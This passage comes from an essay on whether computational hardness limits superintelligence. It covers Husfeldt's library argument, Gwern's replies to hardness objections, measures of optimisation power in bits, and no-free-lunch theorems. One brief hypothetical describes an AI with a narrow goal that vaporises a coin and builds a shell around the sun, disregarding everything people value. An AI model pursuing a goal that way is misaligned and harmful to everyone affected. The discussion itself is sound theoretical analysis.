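Husfeldt (2015) thought Bostrom had still not taken the combinatorial explosion seriously enough. *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"), a review of the book for a Swedish philosophy journal, borrows from Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library of all possible books. In Husfeldt's library, each volume contains computer code. Most of it is gibberish, but one volume prints "Hello, world!" and another contains ELIZA, a simple conversation program from 1966. If the mind is a form of computation, some volume would answer every question as Einstein would have.

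Husfeldt also accepted that some volume describes a mind far superior to any human one. Otherwise Einstein's brain would be about as intelligent as the laws of logic allow, and it seems unlikely that evolution on Earth reached that limit in a few million generations. But he thought it was a fallacy to conclude that people would eventually come across this volume, which he called the monster.

The program that prints "Hello, world!" is 23 characters long. With an alphabet of 128 characters, there are about $3 \times 10^{48}$ sequences of that length. Husfeldt calculated that a computer performing a billion operations a second since the Big Bang would not have checked every sequence of 13 characters. Using a million such computers would increase the searchable length by fewer than three characters.

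A beginner can type the same program in a few seconds. They know what "print" does and what the message should be, so they consider almost none of the other sequences.

Husfeldt knew that better methods than exhaustive search exist. The human brain evolved through small improvements, so there must be some gradient, or uphill path, through the library. He thought that nobody knew how to recognise this gradient or follow it efficiently. Researchers had studied many innocent-looking computational problems for more than a generation, and for many of them they still had no better method than exhaustive search. However, he admitted that he was betting the future of civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he could not even define, and concluded that it might be wise to take Bostrom's concern seriously anyway.

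Husfeldt's complaint that Bostrom paid almost no attention to these limits was not quite fair, since Bostrom discussed combinatorial explosion in chapters 1 and 10. Husfeldt's example was Bostrom's remark that once scientists can automatically emulate small amounts of brain tissue, emulating a whole brain becomes a problem of scaling. Husfeldt answered that scaling was the entire problem. But emulating a brain means copying an existing design, which requires no search through a library. Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, expected the work to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the brain, or perhaps as a low power of it.

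In the comments below that reply, Husfeldt said he had not meant to claim exponential growth. For the sake of argument, he supposed that the work grows with the square of the number of neurons. With a billion neurons, a low figure for a human brain, each step of the emulation would take $10^{18}$ operations. Another commenter pointed out that a neuron has only about 1,000 connections, which would reduce the number to $10^{12}$. The two estimates differ by a factor of a million, but neither involves a combinatorial explosion.

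### Whether the library has structure

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, agreed with Husfeldt that exhaustive search was hopeless. He also agreed that if the library had no structure, the argument would end there, because no method could do better. Theorems about search make this precise. But without structure, people could not write useful programs.

Häggström compared the Library of Turing to a library imagined by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which holds every DNA sequence of up to about ten billion letters. Its number of volumes has about six billion digits. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have lived on Earth. Evolution therefore arrived at eyes, wings and brains after trying practically none of the possible sequences. Häggström thought the Library of Turing was probably at least as easy to search, and that people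 could also use their intelligence to make large jumps that evolution can't.

This is a good answer to the objection that the library is too large for anyone to find the monster, but it is weaker evidence that people will find it. The library may have plenty of structure without containing a path from the programs people can write to a superintelligent one. The human brain is also weaker evidence than it seems that such a path would be easy, because observers would find themselves with brains like that even if evolution had needed enormous luck to produce them. Häggström described the disagreement as one between his intuition and Husfeldt's. His own was that superintelligence had a good chance of arriving before the end of the century, and perhaps much sooner.

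### Husfeldt's judgement of machine learning

Husfeldt thought that if researchers had ever been on the right path, it was in the 1960s, when they tried to program reasoning directly. He considered machine learning an unlikely route because it relied on statistical methods and did not try to model thinking.

That judgement has turned out to be poor. The leading AI systems of 2026 are built with machine learning, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Husfeldt imagined asking the program of Einstein's brain, among other things, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A proof made with AI appeared in November 2026.

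Husfeldt wrote that nobody knew how to follow the gradient, but training a neural network consists of following one. A large network has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. After each batch of examples, backpropagation calculates for every parameter whether a small increase would make the network's error larger or smaller. The training program then moves all of them slightly in the direction that reduces the error. There are far too many possible settings to search exhaustively, but the program visits only a minute fraction of them.

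Following this gradient reduces the error on the training examples, and in 2015 it was far from obvious that doing so would also produce broad abilities. Husfeldt could still be right about the monster. The systems of 2026 do not outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and progress by this method may level off before they do. But his main reason for doubt was that no one had an efficient way of searching the library, and researchers now have one that works much better than he expected.

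### Hard problems and typical cases

Husfeldt's remark about innocent-looking problems refers to results in computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with its size. A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as the square or the cube. A problem is in NP if some method can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, so that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can solve all cases of it.

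The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. The task is to set a list of variables to true or false so that they meet a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false". With n variables there are $2^n$ possible settings. Anyone can quickly check whether a setting meets the conditions, but every known method of finding one that works takes exponentially long on some lists of conditions.

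The words "on some lists" matter because NP-hardness describes the worst case. It implies that any fast method must fail on some inputs, but not that those inputs are common. A problem can be NP-hard even if a program solves all but one in a trillion of the inputs people give it within a second. Many hardness results also apply only to finding an exact or optimal answer, so a slightly worse answer may be much easier to find.

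Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives several examples. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. It is NP-hard, but researchers have found the best route for 85,900 cities, where the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007, they had a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05% of the optimum. A planning program solved a SAT problem with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, without having to undo any choice.

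These methods work because practical problems usually have structure. A good route mostly joins cities that are close together, so the program can ignore nearly all the possible connections. In the SAT problem, each condition involves only a few variables, and fixing the value of one variable often determines the values of others.

Some problems are hard in typical cases as well. Cipher designers look for problems where almost every case is hard, and breaking a good cipher is a lot like opening the silent lock. Even then, an attacker may not have to solve the hard problem. Gwern lists ways in which the US National Security Agency has bypassed strong encryption, such as intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables between data centres and stealing the keys.

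### Naam's argument and Gwern's reply

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, used computational hardness to argue against a sudden intelligence explosion. In posts that Gwern quotes, Naam pointed out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, but simulating chemistry is still hard because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the molecule. If designing minds is like that, each AI will be able to make a smaller improvement than the one before.

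One of the posts assumes that a designer with intelligence 1, such as the original human team, can build an AI with intelligence 2. Suppose that the difficulty of building a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and that the design work done in a given time is proportional to the designer's intelligence. The AI can then build a successor with intelligence $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83. The next two AIs reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series never exceeds 4. If the difficulty instead grows exponentially, by a factor of e for each unit of intelligence, the series levels off at about 3.15.

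These results assume that every designer has the same amount of computing. If each AI has twice as much as the one before, the first series becomes 2, 4, 8 and so on, with no limit. Gwern objects to this assumption in general terms, since intelligent agents can usually get more resources. Gwern also points out that an intelligence explosion would matter even if it stopped, as long as it stopped well above the human level. Even the series that levels off at 3.15 ends with a machine about three times as good at AI research as the team that started it.

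In the other post, Naam calculated that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design only one 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the first AI could copy itself and get one 100% as intelligent with almost no effort.

As Gwern reconstructs it, the wider hardness argument starts from the premises that most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are computationally hard, and that agents can solve hard tasks only when they are small. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than its rivals. Its rewards would be only slightly greater, which would make little difference in the long run.

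The objection's weakest premise is that most tasks are hard in the relevant sense, because an agent rarely needs a method that is exact, fully general and fast in the worst case. Gwern's list of supposedly hard tasks includes training deep neural networks, which developers do routinely because they only need a good setting of the parameters rather than the best one.

Gwern answers the claim that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems by pointing to faster hardware, better code and the option of using more of both. How much this helps depends on the problem. A million times as much computing allows a problem 1,000 times as large if the work grows with the square of the size, but only 20 more switches on the silent lock. The hardness argument therefore keeps much of its force for problems that stay exponential in typical cases.

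The last two links fail in competitive situations, where a small advantage can decide who gets nearly everything, and repeated small advantages add up. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo's 2016 rating with world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating. The ratings implied that Komodo would win about 94% of games, ignoring draws, and so 99.8% of five-game matches. Both players face the same tree of moves, which is too large to search completely, but Komodo is much better at choosing which parts to examine and judging what it finds.

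Chess and Go also count against an argument by Nathan Myhrvold, the former chief technology officer of Microsoft. Gwern quotes him as arguing that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers and that people who work on them will never run out of work. Both games are computationally hard in the sense Myhrvold had in mind, and programs had already overtaken people at both. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

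### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues gave the most formal version of the argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagined an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as needed, each consisting of a situation and what a person might do in it. The engineer may use any learning method but must find a program, no longer than some limit, that picks suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They proved, under an assumption closely related to P ≠ NP, that no efficient method can do this in general.

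The proof is a reduction, which shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. Here the other problem is telling apart two kinds of data source: those that some short program predicts perfectly, and those that no short program predicts much better than chance. Earlier work had established that this problem is hard. An efficient method for learning human-like behaviour from any source of examples would also solve it, so no such method can exist.

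Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The proof covers arbitrary sources of data, including ones built to be as hard as possible to learn, but human behaviour is one particular source and is full of regularities. Guerzhoy argued that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the biases of each learning system. These biases are tendencies to find some patterns more readily than others, and they may suit human behaviour.

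Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. The theorem rules out a method that could learn from any source, but developers need only one that works on the data people produce. The success of language models since the 2010s suggests that such data are much easier to learn from than the worst case. This success doesn't prove that learning can reproduce all of human thinking, but the theorem gives no particular reason to expect that it can't.

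### What P ≠ NP means for a contest with people

Even a hardness result that applies to typical cases may limit people as much as machines. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, observes that P ≠ NP would restrict all classical digital computation and might plausibly restrict human brains too, so it implies nothing about the difference between them. To defeat humanity, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

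The hardness of some problems counts against scenarios in which a superintelligence always finds the best plan in an enormous space, or breaks any cipher by thought alone, but it would not need either ability to repeatedly find somewhat better plans than its human opponents.

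## Measuring optimisation power in bits

If a mind's power is its ability to hit small targets in a large space, one way to measure it is by how small a target the mind hit. Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a formula for this in *Optimization*, and later writers have mostly started from it. The formula depends on the size of the search space, so a larger space can raise a searcher's score even if the searcher does nothing more.

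### The definition

Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its roughly $10^{29}$ atoms would make a working vehicle, and most of those would suit a driver less well than the Corolla does. For example, shuffling the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always leave a car that runs but has no working air conditioner. A few arrangements would be faster or safer, so the Corolla is not optimal, but its designers still had to find one of the very few that are at least as good.

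To turn this into a number, Yudkowsky needs a list of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which ranks them from worst to best. He counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved and divides by the total number of outcomes. This gives the probability that a random pick would do as well. The optimisation power is the negative base-two logarithm of that probability:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of outcomes in the space}}$$

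An outcome that one random pick in four would match scores 2 bits, and an outcome that one in a million would match scores about 20. Taking the logarithm also means that scores for independent problems can be added. A machine that solves a puzzle with eight possible states and one solution scores 3 bits. If it solves a second such puzzle, its total is 6 bits, because random picks would solve both only once in 64 tries.

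The score also indicates how surprising an outcome would be if nothing had been optimising for it. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) therefore treats highly optimised outcomes as strong evidence of an optimiser. But one commenter pointed out that if any optimiser that might be present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there isn't one, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 times.

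An observer also cannot choose the preference ordering after seeing the outcome. Otherwise, any sequence of 30 coin flips would score 30 bits, because the observer could say that somebody wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's test is whether stating a mind's goal and power shortens the full description of what happens, including what happens later. Saying that a mind wanted this particular sequence explains nothing, because it takes at least as long as writing the sequence down.

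### Adding outcomes to the space

If an outcome ranks $r$th best among $N$ outcomes, with no ties, the formula simplifies to $\log_2 N - \log_2 r$. The best outcome gets the maximum score, $\log_2 N$, which is 3 bits when there are eight outcomes. A larger space raises this maximum, but a searcher reaches it only by finding the best outcome.

A searcher that reaches the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, since two of the eight are at least as good as the one it reached. If 1,016 outcomes are added, all worse than the original eight, the same search with the same result scores 9 bits, because only two of the 1,024 outcomes are at least as good.

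The effect depends on which outcomes are added:

| Outcomes added to the original eight | At least as good as the result | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 8 | 2 |
| 1,016 worse ones | 2 of 1,024 | 9 |
| 127 copies of each original | 256 of 1,024 | 2 |
| 1,016 better ones | 1,018 of 1,024 | 0.008 |

The last three spaces are the same size, and the searcher returned the same outcome in each. Any figure in bits therefore depends on a large assumption about what else could have happened.

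Comparisons between searchers in the same space are safer. A searcher that finds the second-best outcome scores 1 bit more than one that finds the fourth-best, however many worse outcomes the space contains.

### What counts as a random try

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a short post in 2012 called *How to measure optimisation power*. It asks what people mean when they say that a solution would take a million random tries to match. Simple counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. Yudkowsky also allowed unequal weights, which form a base distribution, meaning the probabilities that the outcomes would have without optimisation. The score is then

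$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \text{ at least as good as } x} p(y)$$

where p(y) is the probability of outcome y under the base distribution.

Suppose a robot tidies a room. If the only possible outcomes are "tidy" and "untidy", counting gives the robot 1 bit. If the room holds ten objects that could each be in ten places, and only one arrangement is tidy, counting gives it about 33 bits. If the owner instead thinks the room had a one in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits.

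With a base distribution, the maximum score depends on how improbable the best outcome is, rather than on the number of outcomes. This is why the robot can score 11 bits with only two possible outcomes. Adding outcomes that would almost never happen without optimisation barely changes the score. A base distribution therefore solves the padding problem, as long as people can agree on what would have happened without optimisation.

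*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 post, suggests comparing an agent with a reference agent, which might simply do nothing. This works well for the robot, since its owner can set up the same mess twice and leave the robot out once. It is harder when the observer's expectations already account for the agent. If a friend is driving you to the airport, you expect to arrive, so by your own probabilities your arrival scores almost nothing. To measure the friend's optimisation, you have to compare the friend with an imagined driver who takes the same car but turns at random at each junction. You can do this only if you already know which part of the situation is the optimiser.

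People judge how impressive something is against their own base distribution. Yudkowsky observed that a solution seems probable to someone who sees it immediately, so they give it little credit, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. He thought people said that AI had made no progress partly because they compared programs with what was obvious to a person, whereas his formula compares them with random noise.

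### Exhaustive search and easy problems

In the comments on *Optimization*, Tim Tyler objected that the number of bits was "more a function of the size of the problem space than anything else". He also pointed out that if nobody counts the time or the number of evaluations, exhaustive search is usually the best algorithm. This is correct, because with a reliable evaluator exhaustive search gets the maximum score, and a program that goes straight to the same candidate scores no higher.

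Shane Legg, who had worked on defining machine intelligence, made a related objection. He argued that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure. Phil Goetz gave the example of finding the point closest to zero. If each coordinate is a whole number from −50 to 50, the all-zero point scores 13 bits when there are two coordinates and about 6,658 bits when there are 1,000. A program of a few lines can solve either version by setting every coordinate to zero.

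A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require producing ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so there are two solutions, and either scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Many more sequences meet this condition, so a song scores less, although writing one takes far more intelligence. Another commenter imagined two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and one with many. Reaching the highest point gets the same score in both, but a simple hill-climber may get stuck on a lower hill in the second.

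Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring only optimisation power, which is different from effort and intelligence. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, made one large effort and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. Deep Blue still had to find good moves in every game, and Yudkowsky thought it was a more powerful optimiser than Kasparov. He said the example of the ten million bits looks easy because a person immediately sees a short program that solves it. A searcher that could only submit random strings to a black-box tester would find it harder than the song.

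Yudkowsky measured intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. A senior AI researcher had suggested measuring an AI's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input, but Yudkowsky thought these should be counted as resources. He considered natural selection stupid by human standards, even though it had produced butterflies and nobody could yet build one, because human engineers use vastly less time and material. He later added that intelligence has to work across many domains.

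Dividing the score by the resources used corrects for exhaustive search. Two burglars who open 20-switch locks both score 20 bits, but the one whose lock clicks needs far fewer tries. This difference in efficiency comes from the locks, and the burglars may be equally clever. Dividing also doesn't correct for padding. The searcher whose score rose from 2 bits to 9 did the same work both times, so its measured efficiency rose by a factor of 4.5.

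Legg was not satisfied, because Yudkowsky had introduced the number as a way to quantify the power of a mind, and a few lines of code could get an enormous score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. I think both men had a point, but about different uses of the number. It can measure how improbable a result was, whatever produced it, but arguments about superintelligence usually depend on how capable the searcher would be on another problem, which the number doesn't measure.

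The commenter who gave the hill-climbing example suggested averaging scores over a whole class of landscapes, so that the hill-climber would score lower whenever it got stuck. The average would be a better measure of general ability, but someone has to choose the class, and the hill-climber will still get a perfect score if every landscape in it has only one hill.

### Where resource limits enter

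The dispute about exhaustive search continued in the comments on Armstrong's post. One side said the formula depends only on outcomes and preferences, so exhaustive search must score highest. The other said the formula already accounts for resource limits, because it measures what a system actually achieves. On this view, if an AI spends a year on an exhaustive search and someone destroys it before it finishes, it gets no credit for what it might have found later.

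The critic answered that exhaustive search would then have one score after ten minutes and another after ten years, so the algorithm had no definite score. The reply was to score a complete system, including its code, hardware and power supply. This is a reasonable solution, under which a program that can test only 1,000 random candidates scores around 10 bits, however large the space is.

Another commenter's objection still applies after this change. Suppose one machine gets the numbers x and z and has to find a y so that x + y = z, while another has to solve a satisfiability problem. It is easy to choose the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. A pocket calculator would then get the same score as a machine that could quickly solve every satisfiability problem, although the second machine would be one of the most useful inventions in history.

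### How much better is the better outcome?

Armstrong also complained that the formula measures how hard a solution is to find by chance, but not how good the solution is. If an AI's solution scored 10,000 bits more than the human one but was only slightly better, the AI would not be frightening. One commenter thought this was a merit, because the formula correctly reflects that some problems leave little room for improvement.

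An AI can also have a huge effect on the world while scoring very few bits. Suppose an AI wants only to stop a particular coin from landing heads. As a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noted, it can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a shell around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone. Its preference ordering doesn't include the things that matter to everyone else, so destroying them adds nothing to its score.

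In 2023, two posts on the forum LessWrong explored measures that account for how much better one outcome is than another. They used a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the value of a gamble is its average, or expected, utility. The first measure scored an action by the average number of bits of its possible outcomes. Suppose there are three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, and each is equally likely without optimisation. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores $\log_2(3/2)$, or 0.58 bits. A gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes scores higher, at half of $\log_2 3$, or 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is only 2.

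The obvious repair is to weight each outcome by how much better it is than the worst one. Instead of asking how much of the base probability lies on outcomes at least as good as x, the formula asks how much of the expected gain over the worst outcome does:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{u(y) \ge u(x)} p(y)\,(u(y) - u_{\text{worst}})}{\sum_y p(y)\,(u(y) - u_{\text{worst}})}$$

In the example, the best outcome scores $-\log_2(4/7)$, or 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth outcome that has a utility of −1,000 but never happens raises that score to 1.58 bits, almost exactly what the original formula gave. The score then loses nearly all the information about utilities that the repair was meant to add.

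The second post listed six requirements for a better measure:

- It should change smoothly when the probabilities or utilities do.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number should make no difference.
- Adding the same number to every utility should make no difference either.
- An action that leaves expected utility unchanged should score zero.
- An action with higher expected utility should score more.
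- The score of an uncertain action should be the average of the scores of its outcomes.

It then proved that any measure meeting all six has the form

$$OP = \frac{E_a[u] - E_p[u]}{c}$$

where $E_a[u]$ is the expected utility if the agent acts, $E_p[u]$ is the expected utility under the base distribution, and c is a positive unit of measurement.

The proof starts from the last requirement, which makes the measure an average of numbers attached to the outcomes. The fifth requirement means that those numbers rank every gamble in the same order as the utilities do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that two sets of numbers with this property can differ only in their zero point and unit. The fourth requirement fixes the zero point, so only the unit is left to choose.

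The researchers had hoped for a theory of optimisation as fruitful as Claude Shannon's theory of information, but the theorem gives them only expected utility in different units. It doesn't quite rule out something better, since c may depend on the base distribution and the utilities in some clever way. Still, they took it as moderately strong evidence that one of the six requirements must be dropped.

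The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the one about averages. His measure asks for the least disturbance to the base distribution that would raise expected utility by as much as the action did:

$$OP = \min_{q:\ E_q[u] \ge E_a[u]} \ \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Changes that did not help add nothing to an agent's score, because the formula counts only the smallest change that would have been enough. A second term covers actions that make things worse. If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely, raising the chance of the good one to three quarters scores about 0.21 bits. The score grows without limit as that chance approaches 1, even with only two possible outcomes.

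### Robustness and one-shot decisions

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* looks at whether a system keeps reaching its target when it is disturbed, rather than how improbable the result is. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, despite disturbances along the way.

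One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess of 1 and repeatedly reducing the error. If someone changes the current guess to 3 while the program is running, it still ends at 1.414. Most computer programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone did this. The basin has limits, and changing the guess to −3 makes the program end at −1.414 instead. A team building a house is more robust, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the builders will put it back the next day.

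This definition treats the size of a space more sensibly. Adding configurations from which the system never recovers does not enlarge its basin. The basin grows only if the system can reach its target from more starting points, which is a real gain in ability. Flint would measure robustness by how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. A ball rolling into a valley will return to the bottom after a push, but a ball tended by a robot can also get past a barrier.

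The definition counts the ball on its own as an optimising system, which some people find too generous. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki, discusses such cases as "boring optimization". Flint also doesn't say how much smaller than the basin the target has to be, so whether a borderline case counts can depend on how someone draws the two sets.

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people were using "optimisation" for two different kinds of process. A selection process, such as training a neural network, can produce any candidate, get feedback on it and try again, and only its final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path through the world, and every decision along the way matters.

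Yudkowsky's formula suits selection because the search space is explicit and anyone can compare the chosen candidate with a random one. For control, someone has to decide what else could have happened and how likely each alternative was, so the score is much more subjective.

A chess program searches among imagined moves and then plays one, so it can be scored both as a selector inside its model and on how its choice turns out in reality. The two scores can differ widely when a planner's model of the world is poor. A planner that picks the best of a million imagined plans scores about 20 bits inside its model. If its predictions are useless, that plan may be no better than the median one in reality, which scores 1 bit. Imagining more plans easily raises the score inside the model, but the score in reality depends on whether the planner can tell which plans would work.

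### Formal work since 2024

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it picks at random. If there are two ways to go and only one leads to some cheese, an agent that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and an agent that always does so scores 1 bit. With 1,024 ways to go, only one of them leading to the cheese, the second agent would score 10 bits. Because the random baseline gives every option equal probability, this measure also has the cap and the padding problem.

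Other researchers measure what an agent could achieve rather than what it did. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that, for a single choice by a fully rational agent, takes this form:

$$W = \log_2 \sum_s \max_a P(s \mid a)^{\zeta}$$

For each outcome s, the formula finds the action a that makes s most likely and raises the probability of s under that action to the power ζ. It then adds up the results for all outcomes. An agent that can bring about any of eight outcomes with certainty has 3 bits of power. Adding 1,016 outcomes that it can't bring about adds 1,016 zeros to the sum, so the agent still has 3 bits.

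This removes the reward for padding, but it also gives equal weight to outcomes the agent wants and outcomes it doesn't. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) similarly criticises empowerment, an older measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next, because it does not measure what people can still attain by their own standards. The paper also criticises POWER, which averages, over many possible goals, the best value an agent could get. An agent that receives large rewards whatever it does has a high POWER score, even if it controls nothing.

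Two other papers from 2026 treat the strength of optimisation as a setting of the optimiser instead of calculating it from the result. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the setting limits how far an agent's choice of policy can move from a uniform distribution. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* uses a "Boltzmann optimizer", which moves probability from low-valued states to high-valued ones. In the standard form of this rule, the optimiser multiplies each state's initial probability by $e^{kv}$, where v is the state's value and k is the optimising power, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

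Padding has the opposite effect on this kind of optimiser. If there are eight equally likely states with values from 0 to 7 and k is 1, the optimiser reaches the best state with a probability of 63%. Adding 1,016 states with a value of 0 lowers this probability to 40%, if all 1,024 states start out equally likely and k stays at 1.

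## What theorems say about large spaces of plans and hypotheses

Husfeldt and Häggström agreed that no method can beat exhaustive search in a space without structure. Mathematicians have proved several versions of that claim and worked out how much a searcher gains from different kinds of prior knowledge. The results are less encouraging for plans and designs than for hypotheses, because a searcher often has to test plans one at a time, while a single observation can rule out a huge number of hypotheses.

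### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, where a problem assigns a score to every candidate in the search space. On average across these problems, a program that always moves towards higher scores finds the highest one no sooner than a program that always moves towards lower scores.

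The theorem has several conditions:

- The numbers of candidates and possible scores are finite.
- The searcher learns about the problem only by picking a candidate and seeing its score. It can use everything it has seen so far, but it never tries the same candidate twice.
- Its performance depends only on the scores it finds, and not on how long it spends computing.
- The average gives every possible scoring the same weight.

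Computing time between tries doesn't count, so the theorem applies to a superintelligence as much as to a simple program. It doesn't cover branch and bound, a method that scores partial solutions and discards every way of completing a bad one.

A small case shows why the theorem is true. Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible scorings. A searcher can try two candidates and keep the better one.

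| Scores of A, B, C | Try A and B | Try B and C | Try A, then B if A scored 1, otherwise C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

In six of the eight scorings, every method finds a candidate that scores 1. Whichever candidate the searcher tries first scores 0 in four of the scorings, and the next candidate also scores 0 in two of those four, so the searcher fails in two of the eight. The method in the last column uses A's score to choose the second candidate, but this doesn't help, because A's score is no evidence about B or C.

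The general proof works in the same way. In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, Häggström points out that giving every scoring equal weight amounts to choosing each candidate's score separately at random. The searcher can then learn nothing about untried candidates from the ones it has tried. He compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

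### Problems with structure

Most of the possible scorings look like random noise. Suppose the lock with 20 switches has a display showing a number from 0 to 20. There are $21^{1,048,576}$ ways to assign such numbers to its settings, a number with about 1.4 million digits. Only 1,048,576 of these assignments, one for each possible correct setting, make the display show how many switches are correct. A burglar who flips switches one at a time does very well on those assignments, but no better than chance on average over all possible assignments.

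Structure can make some searches better than others. Suppose the three candidates stand in a row, with B in the middle, and B's score always matches at least one neighbour's. This rules out the scorings 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. In the six that remain, trying A and B finds a 1 four times, but trying A and C finds one five times. Trying the two ends works better because B's score is likely to match A's.

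*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, describes a sharper version of the theorem. If the scorings in a set are equally likely, all algorithms do equally well if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that rearranging the scores in any of its scorings among the candidates gives a scoring that is also in the set. The set of six fails this test because it contains 1, 0, 0 but not 0, 1, 0. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of the eight scorings pass. Igel and Toussaint report that this share becomes negligible in larger spaces, and that practical problems are unlikely to form such a set.

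*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) compares algorithms on restricted sets of functions and finds that some groups of algorithms are more efficient than others. The sharper version of the No Free Lunch theorem already permits such differences, although the paper presents them as a challenge to the theorem's universality.

Structure doesn't help a searcher who has no idea what it is. If any of the three candidates might be the one in the middle, every pair has the same average rate of finding a 1, which is 13 cases out of 18. Wolpert and Macready argue more generally that the existence of structure in a problem is no reason to prefer one algorithm to another unless the choice reflects what that structure is.

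The silent lock does meet the condition for the theorem, because any setting might be the one that opens it. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives a formula for the average number of tries. If m of N candidates are solutions, and they could be anywhere, every searcher needs (N + 1)/(m + 1) tries on average to find one. For the lock with 20 switches, this is about 524,000. If three settings opened it, the average would fall to about 262,000. When there are many solutions, the average depends almost entirely on the share of the space they make up, so a larger space with the same share needs about the same number of tries.

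Random search easily finds candidates that are good compared with the rest of the space. The computer scientist Thomas English, quoted in *Intelligent Design explained* (2006), calculated that 916 random tries have a 99.99% chance of finding a candidate better than 99% of the space, however large the space is. Such a candidate may still be of little use, because if only one plan in a trillion works, a plan that beats 99% of the others will almost certainly fail.

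### Conservation of information

William Dembski, a prominent advocate of intelligent design, and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, used results like these to measure how much a search depends on knowledge of the problem. In *Conservation of Information in Search*, they compare a search with random guessing. If a random guess succeeds with probability p and the search succeeds with probability q, the search has an active information of

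$$I_+ = \log_2 \frac{q}{p}$$

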